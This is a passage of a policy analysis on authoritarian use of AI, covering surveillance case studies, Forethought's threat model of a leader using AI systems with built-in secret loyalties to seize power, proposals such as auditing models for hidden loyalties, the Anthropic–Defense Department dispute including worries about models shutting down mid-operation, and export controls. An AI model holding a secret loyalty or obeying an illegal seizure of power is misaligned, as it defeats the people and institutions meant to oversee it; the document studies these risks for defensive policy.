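| EU, for people inside it | Binding measure | AI Act bans, with exceptions for police and national security |
| EU, for people abroad | Money or enforcement | Export licensing and the human rights programme |
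| United Kingdom | Money or enforcement | Export licensing and the fund with Canada |
| Germany | Money or enforcement | Licensing under EU export rules |
| Canada | Money or enforcement | The fund with the United Kingdom |
| Australia and Japan | Stated aim | Voluntary export code |
| India | Mention | 2021 statement with the G7 |
| Council of Europe | Binding measure, once in force | AI treaty |
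| Freedom Online Coalition | Money or enforcement | Digital Defenders Partnership |
| G7 | Stated aim | 2025 statement on transnational repression |
| AI summits | Mention | General references to human rights |
| UN bodies | Stated aim | UNESCO recommendation against mass surveillance |

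## Do democracies guard against authoritarian use of AI at home?

An elected leader can become an autocrat and use the surveillance systems that earlier governments bought. Suppose a city installs cameras that read licence plates so that police can find stolen cars. The cameras also record every car parked near a political rally. A later government that wanted a list of its opponents' supporters could search the records. According to the index that Feldstein and Joshi use, digital repression has already risen in some democracies, including the United States and Italy.

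Courts, legislatures, independent auditors, and officials who refuse improper orders give democracies some protection against authoritarian use of AI at home. These checks work fairly well for tools that outsiders can examine, such as welfare software, but are weaker in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where much of the work is secret.

### Six AI systems compared

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) asked whether the features that make AI useful for repression differ between democracies and autocracies. They chose six AI systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or similar purposes. Each system had to have enough public documentation in English, and together the six had to cover a range of political regimes. They used procurement notices, audits, leaks and investigative journalism to follow each system through ten stages, including design,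 purchase, testing, launch and oversight.

| System | Where | Purpose | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Track vehicles by licence plate | Police give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in public places | Officers decide for themselves what use is proportionate |
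| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detect welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommend military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flag people as security threats | Simple rules, not AI predictions, determined detentions |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by facial recognition | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

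Sania and colleagues expected the features to vary with the type of regime but found no clear pattern. Both democratic and authoritarian governments merged databases, reused data collected for other purposes, left gaps in the law and adopted safeguards that users could ignore, none of which requires advanced AI.

The systems escape oversight in different ways. Sfera and the Xinjiang platform are highly centralised, so few institutions can block them. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for example, exempts intelligence and law enforcement. Flock's network is spread across more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers, which include businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data. If one town cancels its contract, cameras in neighbouring towns still operate. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws, and the company cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

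The study can't show that democracies are as exposed as autocracies, because the researchers looked only for features that enable repression and left those that protect against it for later work. Their evidence suggests a difference. Independent evaluators tested the Amsterdam and British systems, and Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias and the software performed worse than the existing process. Nothing similar happened in Moscow or Xinjiang. But the British vans and the Flock network are still expanding. Lavender is weaker evidence about protection at home, since Israel used it in a war, on people who cannot vote in Israeli elections.

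Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with evidence from more countries. The campaign group examined social media monitoring, facial recognition, phone extraction, mass interception of communications and spyware. It found democratic and authoritarian governments using them in ways that erode human rights, often with little transparency and no way for victims to seek redress. It argues that some of these tools are too intrusive to use at all. Case studies like these can show that abuses occur in democracies, but not how common they are. Several of the technologies also don't need AI.

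### When nobody can refuse an order

Forethought is concerned with a more extreme possibility, in which a leader uses AI to seize power outright. Its argument has five steps:

1. Leaders depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, delay it or expose it.
2. AI becomes able to do these people's jobs, and governments adopt it to save money or keep up with rivals.
3. The AI systems obey one person, either openly or because someone has built in a secret loyalty.
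4. That person orders an illegal seizure of power, and there are too few people left in the right jobs to stop it.
5. The new ruler then replaces even loyal supporters with AI.

A ruler wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If an order needs *n* people to carry it out, and each independently refuses with probability *p*, then

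chance that everyone obeys = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an order needs 500 people to carry it out and each has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is less than 1%. With five people, that chance rises to about 95%. In practice, refusals are not independent, and a ruler can often replace one person who refuses. But replacing people takes time and may alert others, so automating their work would still remove an obstacle for the ruler.

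The third step is the most doubtful. Armed forces have good reasons to test their weapons and to keep any one person from controlling all of them. Forethought expects this scrutiny but thinks it could fail in a crisis. A government might, for example, rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict.

AI could also weaken democracy without a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could check every tax return, permit and campaign donation of the opposition for minor violations while ignoring violations by allies. Each case might be lawful by itself, which would make the pattern hard to challenge in court.

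### Watching civil servants

Nagawa's argument in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* applies even if civil servants keep their jobs. They can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think. But states now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. That makes it easier to find officials who resist, so Nagawa wants the law to protect them better.

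There is good evidence that such officials matter. During Trump's first term, a career civil servant revealed the attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to impeachment proceedings, according to Lawfare. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) points out that a president's orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, for tasks such as assessing disaster damage and spotting fraudulent bills, but replacing civil servants with AI agents was a new idea.

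Civil servants are not a reliable check on authoritarian use of AI. In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's AI, and agencies began to comply the same day. A federal judge later found the order unlawful, but most officials probably assumed it was legal, and they had little reason to risk their careers over a software contract. They might behave differently if a president told them to open files on journalists.

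Officials' independence can also be undemocratic. An official who quietly obstructs a lawful policy is defying the voters who chose it. Governments also have legitimate reasons to monitor their staff for corruption or leaks to foreign spies. Nagawa's case is therefore strongest as an argument for specific protections rather than for autonomy in general. These would protect people who refuse or report illegal orders, and stop a government from using security data to find out how its staff vote.

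### Can courts and legislatures fill the gap?

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to overturn the declaration. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* emphasises that some commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a worse outcome. Parliament's vote also mattered, but lawmakers could hold it only because soldiers didn't clear the chamber by force, and robots that obeyed only the president might have cleared it.

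Legislatures have more influence earlier, because they control the money. An American president couldn't openly replace the army with robots without years of funding from Congress. Lawmakers could attach conditions to that money if they understood the programmes they were funding. Forethought worries that they often lack the access and expertise to do so, and that the most dangerous programmes would be classified.

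Courts can stop unlawful programmes, but usually only after someone sues, and people can't easily sue over surveillance they don't know about. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign intelligence programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

Existing procurement law is a weak safeguard against Forethought's scenario. It lets the government exclude a supplier who might sabotage a military system, but it doesn't settle whether a working system should obey an illegal order from the president. According to Forethought, the only rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw, and there are no specific rules for general-purpose AI in the armed forces.

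### Has any government adopted Forethought's proposals?

Forethought wants governments to establish rules before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. Its main proposals are that:

- government AI systems should follow the law and not serve partisan interests
- no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup
- armed forces should use AI from several independent suppliers
- auditors should check AI models for secret loyalties
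- agencies should log their use of AI and report suspicious behaviour to courts or legislative committees
- whistleblowers in security agencies should be able to talk to Congress

The United States has partial safeguards against authoritarian use of AI. An executive order requires government AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would like Congress to make this requirement law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for 2026 requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the Defense Department's models. The department also has several AI suppliers. But Forethought says that democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force is "currently not in place and not on track to happen".

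Some of the proposals would be hard to put into practice. A model that followed the law would have to decide what the law required when a president and a court disagreed. If it refused too often, it could fail soldiers in an emergency. Forethought acknowledges these problems and sees them as a reason to start early.

Having several suppliers reduces the danger that one company's hidden code will control the army, but it also lets a government switch to a willing supplier when another refuses to help with something.

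### American rules on government AI and purchased data

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued rules for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. These rules could protect people when faulty software denies them a benefit. But agencies can waive some requirements, and the rules don't cover national security systems. Trump's June 2026 memorandum does cover security agencies, but it bans only surveillance that other laws already prohibit.

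Those laws include the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. It generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise rights such as free speech and peaceful protest. The Act doesn't mention AI, but it addresses the danger of a government compiling files on its critics. Its largest gap is an exception for records relevant to authorised law enforcement, which a government could stretch by treating protest as a public order problem.

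Government purchases of personal data are another gap in legal protections. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Yet apps collect similar data, and brokers sell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data and didn't think the ruling required it to get a warrant. It said staff had received permission to search the American part of the data five times in two and a half years.

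AI makes this gap more important because it can search data that would be of limited use to an analyst reading line by line. Given the movements of a million phones, software could find every phone that visited both a union office and a protest, match each one to a home address, and add the owner's purchases and social media posts. Each item may be legal to buy, but together they can reveal as much as a wiretap. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2026 Forethought still listed the data broker loophole as a problem to fix.

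### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a contract dispute made domestic surveillance a national controversy. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 it told the company to remove its limits on the department's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

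Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

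Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

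Hegseth's point about elections is serious. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that can forbid one use might later forbid a legitimate one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

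The assurance that mass surveillance is illegal leaves room for dispute, because the department and Anthropic may define the term differently. If an agency buys location data on millions of Americans and uses Claude to analyse it, the department's lawyers might consider that lawful while Anthropic considers it mass surveillance. Congress could resolve the disagreement by defining what is allowed, which would also answer Hegseth's objection to letting a company decide.

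On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude suppliers from sensitive systems, and told military contractors to end all business with it. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a step that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

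The courts have disagreed about these measures. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority called the designation reasonable and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At an earlier hearing the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

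On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google have supported Anthropic in court.

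The ban on surveillance was a weak safeguard even before the dispute. Judge Lin's order describes it as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or a journalist. The ban also protected only Americans.

Still, the dispute has made other companies' limits less secure. Forethought had hoped that contract terms would be a durable check, because a government can't change them by itself. Through his "any lawful use" policy, Hegseth is using the department's buying power to remove such terms, and the punishment of Anthropic shows other suppliers that they could be punished for refusing. If the full court sides with Anthropic, companies will be safer from retaliation, but the department can still give its contracts to a competitor.

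Some members of Congress have tried to set limits themselves. An amendment to the 2027 defence bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee, would bar the Defense Department from funding AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. That could stop illegal wiretaps. But if the government is right that it needs no warrant to buy data, the amendment wouldn't cover those purchases, which are what the two sides disagree about most.

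### Privacy, bias or power?

Governments mostly treat their own use of AI as a matter of privacy, bias, safety and efficiency. Many of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied set out measures for AI in public administration, but hardly any treat concentrated power as a risk. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing that risk by banning several uses that would help an autocrat, but it exempts national security uses.

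Rules written for other reasons can also protect democracy. Amsterdam shut down its fraud software because of bias and poor performance, which also removed the risk that a future city government would misuse it. A limit on how long police keep licence-plate records protects protesters as well as ordinary drivers.

But a system can pass a bias test and still be dangerous. If facial recognition works equally well on every ethnic group, a government can use it to identify and arrest protesters from any of them, and greater accuracy makes this easier. A privacy review might approve the system because the police store the images securely and only authorised officers can search them. Neither check covers what would happen if the person authorising the searches wanted to stay in office illegally.

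In the 1970s, a U.S. Senate investigation led by Frank Church revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a special court's approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps in the United States. The law treated surveillance as a power that presidents of either party might abuse. The current U.S. rules for high-impact AI deal mainly with harm to individuals, and they largely leave the agencies that Church investigated to regulate their own use of AI.

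## What more could governments do, and would it work?

Governments could make it harder for autocracies to get AI for repression and give more help to the people those regimes watch, such as dissidents and journalists. Withholding technology works best for things that few countries can make, such as advanced chips, and badly for cameras and language models, which a police force can get elsewhere. Helping dissidents and journalists doesn't depend on what other countries sell, but it can't stop a regime from arresting them.

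Some people favour a larger plan, in which democracies build a long lead in AI and use it to contain autocracies. A lead could give democracies more time, but people living under autocracies would benefit only if democracies used that time to help them.

### Conditions on cloud and AI services

A police force that rents computing power or a language model depends on its supplier every day, so the supplier can set conditions and cut off a customer who breaks them. Freedom House researchers, writing in Just Security, want companies that build AI for governments to check for human rights risks and consult local civil society groups, especially in countries whose internet Freedom House rates "not free". A company might ask which agency will use the system, write forbidden uses into the contract and inspect the system later. Governments could make such checks compulsory for any company that wants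 an export loan or a public contract.

Microsoft has enforced a condition of this kind, though against a customer in Israel, which isn't an autocracy. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which forbids the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians, cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services in September. But Microsoft learned about the recordings only from journalists. The unit also reportedly planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, so a condition may just send customers to a competitor if only one supplier enforces it.

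Suppliers also need to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The department was mainly worried about cyberattacks, but the same checks could reveal when a customer is an interior ministry or one of its contractors. Anthropic already refuses access to any business, wherever it operates, whose majority owners are based in a restricted region such as China, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony for the company.

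Customers can lie, however. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese AI companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and train their own on it. A supplier that can miss thousands of accounts can easily miss one that belongs to a secret police force. Checking only large customers would avoid burdening students and small businesses, but it would miss an agency that sorts messages on two dozen rented chips.

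Some regimes are also trying to do without foreign services, which would leave foreign cloud companies unable to shut off their AI. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025. According to Just Security, a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost all connection to the global internet.

### Sanctions and investment bans

Sanctions and investment bans pressure a company's finances and managers, whatever it sells. Since 2018, US lawmakers from both parties have pressed for sanctions over the surveillance of Uyghurs, including sanctions on companies that help carry it out.

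In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, saying that its software could pick out Uyghurs by their faces. The company was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. It postponed the sale by a few weeks, excluded American investors and found Chinese ones. It still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, close to its original target.

Sandvine, the Canadian company that left 32 countries after the US blacklisted it, had no such friendly investors at home. Financial pressure is therefore most likely to work against companies in democracies and against smaller companies that depend on Western money.

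A broader US rule, which took effect in January 2025, bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for mass surveillance, among other purposes. As issued, it covered only China, Hong Kong and Macau, so an American could still finance a company that wrote the same software for a Gulf monarchy. Extending the rule to any company that sells such software to a repressive police force would be a simple change to the text, but officials would then have to investigate US partners as well as rivals.

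### Cheaper alternatives to Chinese systems

Many governments buy Chinese systems because they can afford them. Qi reports in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back* that China has offered surveillance technology with soft loans to Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* proposes that the United States promote its own open-source models and invest in digital public infrastructure in the markets China is courting.

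But the subsidised products would reduce repression only if they had safeguards, such as a permanent log of every search, automatic deletion of old video, or a technical lock that opens only with a court order. An open-source model can't reliably enforce these safeguards, because anyone who downloads it can remove them. And a ruler who wants to find dissidents has no reason to choose a product with such safeguards, even if it's cheaper.

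The offer makes more sense for weak democracies, where judges and opposition parties still have some influence over what the government buys. It could also help with hospitals, schools and tax offices, which don't want to spy on anyone but may hand their data to whoever builds their systems.

Offers of funding don't always keep buyers from using Chinese equipment, though. A US government lender offered up to $500 million to a group of companies bidding for a telephone licence in Ethiopia, on condition that they not spend it on Chinese equipment. The group won the licence in 2021 and later built its network partly with equipment from Huawei.

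### Tools for dissidents and journalists

Anti-censorship tools send a person's internet traffic through servers abroad, so that the censor can't see which sites they visit. Laura Cunningham, the president of the Open Technology Fund, said in 2024 that the fund had supported about nine million users of such tools a month for a decade, and that the number had since more than quadrupled, largely because of demand in Russia and Iran. A government that wanted quick results could restore steady funding to programmes like the fund's, which the US administration tried to cut in 2025.

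The tools need some connection to the outside world. When mass protests began in January 2026, Iran cut its people off from the global internet altogether. Satellite terminals can get around a shutdown, but they are expensive, and the police can find and seize them.

Governments could also pay for AI that helps activists, for example by translating testimony, searching leaked documents or checking a phone for spyware. These programs would be safest on the activist's own computer, because no company would then hold records that the police could demand. Open models are useful because activists can run them this way. Just Security describes an experiment in which DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labour organising than Gemini or ChatGPT did, but suppressed it more aggressively. Developers can undo some of that suppression. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity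 released a version of an open DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid.

Foreign help can also endanger the people who accept it. Many autocracies prosecute activists who take foreign money, and the charges are more believable if the governments providing the money also use AI for covert operations. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". If they did, a regime could more easily portray a journalist with a foreign transcription program as a spy. Democracies could reduce this danger, though not remove it, by keeping aid to civil society separate from intelligence work and publishing the rules for that aid.

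### An illustration of substitution

The effect of withholding technology depends on how much of it the buyer can replace. As an illustration, suppose that democracies supply 30% of a country's surveillance technology and stop, and that the buyer replaces 80% of what they withhold:

fall in supply = share withheld × (1 − share replaced)

0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.06

The country loses 6% of its supply. If it could replace nothing, it would lose the full 30%.

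Withholding a component can do more than withholding finished systems, because other countries may also use the component in the systems they make. Suppose half of the surveillance systems an authoritarian country buys, including Chinese ones, need a chip that only democracies can supply. If the democracies withhold the chip and nobody finds a substitute, the country's supply of these systems falls by half.

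| What democracies withhold | Share of supply affected | Share replaced | Fall in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own finished systems | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| Their own finished systems, no substitute | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| A chip that half of all systems need, no substitute | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The same chip, with some smuggling | 50% | 20% | 40% |

The deals that Beraja and colleagues counted suggest how the first row might look in practice. American companies made about 9% of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies. If the United States withdrew alone and buyers replaced 80% of the lost deals, supply would fall by less than 2%. If every supplier outside China joined in, the withdrawal would affect 74% of deals, and supply would fall by about 15% at the same replacement rate, or more if the remaining sellers couldn't keep up. Deals vary greatly in size, so these counts give only a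 rough idea of the gain from cooperation.

A few components have almost no substitutes. According to Just Security, Taiwanese companies make 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has 90% of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers rely on. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

But 4% of Nvidia's output is still a huge number of chips for a small country's police. China couldn't replace Nvidia in its own largest data centres with that many, but it could easily spare enough to equip a few foreign interior ministries. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, China can export its older chips because its own companies run on American ones. If that is right, selling American chips to Alibaba could free up Chinese chips for a secret police force on another continent. Governments therefore have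 a reason to consider repression when they license chip sales to China, even if the buyer looks harmless.

The formula measures the drop in equipment, but repression may drop by less, because a police force that loses 6% of its supply will probably give up its least useful cameras first. The force may also pay more for worse replacements, which the formula leaves out. Some people would refuse the sale even if the buyer could replace everything, because they don't want their own country's companies to take part in repression.

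### Can autocracies simply use Chinese or open models?

Controls on access to American models look weak when a government can download a good model from elsewhere for free. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models.

Anthropic replies that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best work to themselves. That might limit what autocracies can download in the future, but the models already available can sort messages well. Governments could still restrict chips and technical support. Since sorting messages takes few chips, the objection about open models is strong for routine surveillance and weaker for the extreme cases.

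### Do controls push buyers towards China?

R Street argues that export restrictions push countries toward Chinese AI. It describes a backlash among allies that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed in a restricted middle tier, and says countries are turning to Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek because they are cheap and easy to get. That rule, which is no longer in force, was unusually broad. A restriction that applied only to police and intelligence agencies with a record of abuse would give a Polish or Indian company no reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

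Export controls might also help China's industry by forcing it to develop its own technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. It also cites histories of the Cold War that found no substantial evidence that export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that executives at leading Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage a main constraint.

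The evidence on chips favours Anthropic's position for now, because Huawei's low output is a measure of results rather than of effort, as research spending and patents are. But the controls on chips have been in place only since 2022, too short a time to rule out China catching up in the 2030s. Surveillance cameras differ from chips because Chinese companies already lead that market.

### Who decides which countries are autocracies?

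Officials could use human rights as a pretext, condemning a rival's customers as dictators while calling their own customers partners. Washington already offers its AI export packages to friendly monarchies while warning about Chinese surveillance. In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and Beijing called this a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

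AI companies have an interest in the answer too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race its chief executive wants to regulate, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on Chinese competitors would help the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also invested in Anthropic in its September 2025 funding round. These interests don't make Anthropic's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to gain.

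Governments could answer the charge that their sales restrictions are a trade weapon by judging countries on their conduct instead of their alliances. They could publish their criteria, apply them to every country, use ratings from several independent organisations and explain each exception. The charge would be hard to sustain if the rules blocked sales to Saudi Arabia's secret police as readily as sales to China's.

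Governments could also set better rules for their own surveillance. *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy on Responsible Digital Surveillance Reform* (Sharma, 2021) argues that poorly regulated police surveillance in the United States makes American criticism of other countries look hypocritical. Better rules at home would protect Americans and make it easier to persuade other governments to adopt the same limits.

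### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

An official who spends a year on export licences for facial recognition can't spend that year on engineered pathogens or on AI that escapes human control. If AI killed millions of people or escaped human control, it would matter less which governments had used it for surveillance. Dissidents were also getting help long before AI, so governments may have little to add.

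The Delphi study gives this objection only limited support. Its experts expected precautions to reduce the danger from power centralization almost as much as the danger from weapons and cyberattacks. The two kinds of work also need different people. An expert on how the Egyptian police buy software could not easily switch to testing whether models give advice on pathogens. The human rights rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have brought it so few licence applications that processing them would have taken little money from other work.

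The two goals can still conflict in diplomacy, because pressing for one can make the other harder to achieve. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but thinks it might work against biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." A government that demands an end to surveillance in Xinjiang may find it harder to get China's help with pathogens. Diplomats have pursued both kinds of goal at once before, when the United States negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union while supporting Soviet dissidents.

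Even someone deeply worried about AI-enabled autocracy may want to leave it out of some laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposes letting the US government block dangerous models after independent tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not repression. Amodei wants the power limited to these risks and protected against political favouritism. This caution makes sense because a president who could ban a model for helping authoritarians could also ban one that helped his opponents. Better safety testing therefore might not reduce repression, which would need separate measures.

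### Would a lead for democracies be enough?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that powerful AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A ruler who had it could command millions of armed drones, read every message in the country and identify people who disagreed with the government even if they never said so. Other countries could defend themselves only with AI of similar power. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever takes the lead may keep it.

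He concludes that democracies must develop advanced AI before authoritarian regimes do. He says blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to China is perhaps the most important single step, because China is several years behind in mass-producing them.

Amodei doesn't think a lead is enough. He also wants firm limits on surveillance and propaganda within democracies, close scrutiny of AI companies, and an international taboo that would treat some uses of AI as crimes against humanity. In June he also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and require members to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the same standards. Unlike Pax Silica, which admitted Gulf monarchies, this coalition would give a government a reason to change how it treats its people.

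Qi doubts that a taboo or treaty would hold, since an autocracy can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, and inspectors would struggle to detect the cheating. Offering access to chips in return for joining would give autocracies a stronger incentive than a treaty alone. But a ruler who thinks that surveillance keeps him in power may forgo the chips, and inspectors would still have to check whether those who joined were complying.

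The weakest part of the plan is its account of how a lead would help people who live under autocracies. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, China gets the abilities of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. Police in Chengdu could find a dissident with AI that is good enough for the task, even if America's is better. Amodei warns that several powers could reach a balance in which none could conquer the others but each could repress its own population. A lead would postpone that for a year or two. Anthropic also expects a lead to give America leverage over China, but the American government might not use it to oppose repression, since its recent negotiators have mostly asked for other things.

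A large lead might also provoke a conflict. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague, because one country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. For repression, the relevant question is which tasks China's police could do with the newest models that they couldn't do with last year's.

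### Does talk of a race weaken safeguards?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against the idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. It rejects three premises that it says the idea depends on: that a short-term gain in speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

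Its evidence on the first point is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular user ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, which helped others catch up.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, thinks that model rankings are the wrong measure. The American lead in research may be only a few months, but the lead in computing power is about nine to one and would take years to close. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research. The United States could spend the same half unit and have far more left for running AI:

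(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

That is 17 times as much as China would have left. On this view, the United States can slow down for safety without falling behind, as long as it keeps control of the chips. It doesn't need weaker rules to hold such a lead, and careless development can shrink the lead, because a rival who steals a model gains months of work at once.

Amodei has moved towards a similar position. He wants compulsory safety tests like those in aviation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he calls for slower progress, coordinated first among companies in democracies and then, if possible, with authoritarian governments. Anthropic also accepts that a close race discourages safeguards, and presents this as another reason to get further ahead. The argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* therefore applies mostly to other people who want to win the race.

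But those other people may have more influence. According to Bauschard, Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A company that dislikes a safety rule can then claim that the lead is too small to allow it, and the claim is hard to refute because nobody agrees on how to measure the lead. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban didn't become law, but if it had, it could have blocked state limits on how police use AI, which have nothing to do with how fast companies build models.

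China's rules suggest that an AI race can lead governments to remove the wrong safeguards. In July 2023, its government dropped a plan to license generative AI in advance, which made life easier for companies. But it kept the security assessments and the requirement that AI uphold "core socialist values", so it still controlled what people could read.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark altogether rejects the strategy of keeping democracies ahead in AI. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI more capable than people, so the winner of a race might end up with a system that no government can control.

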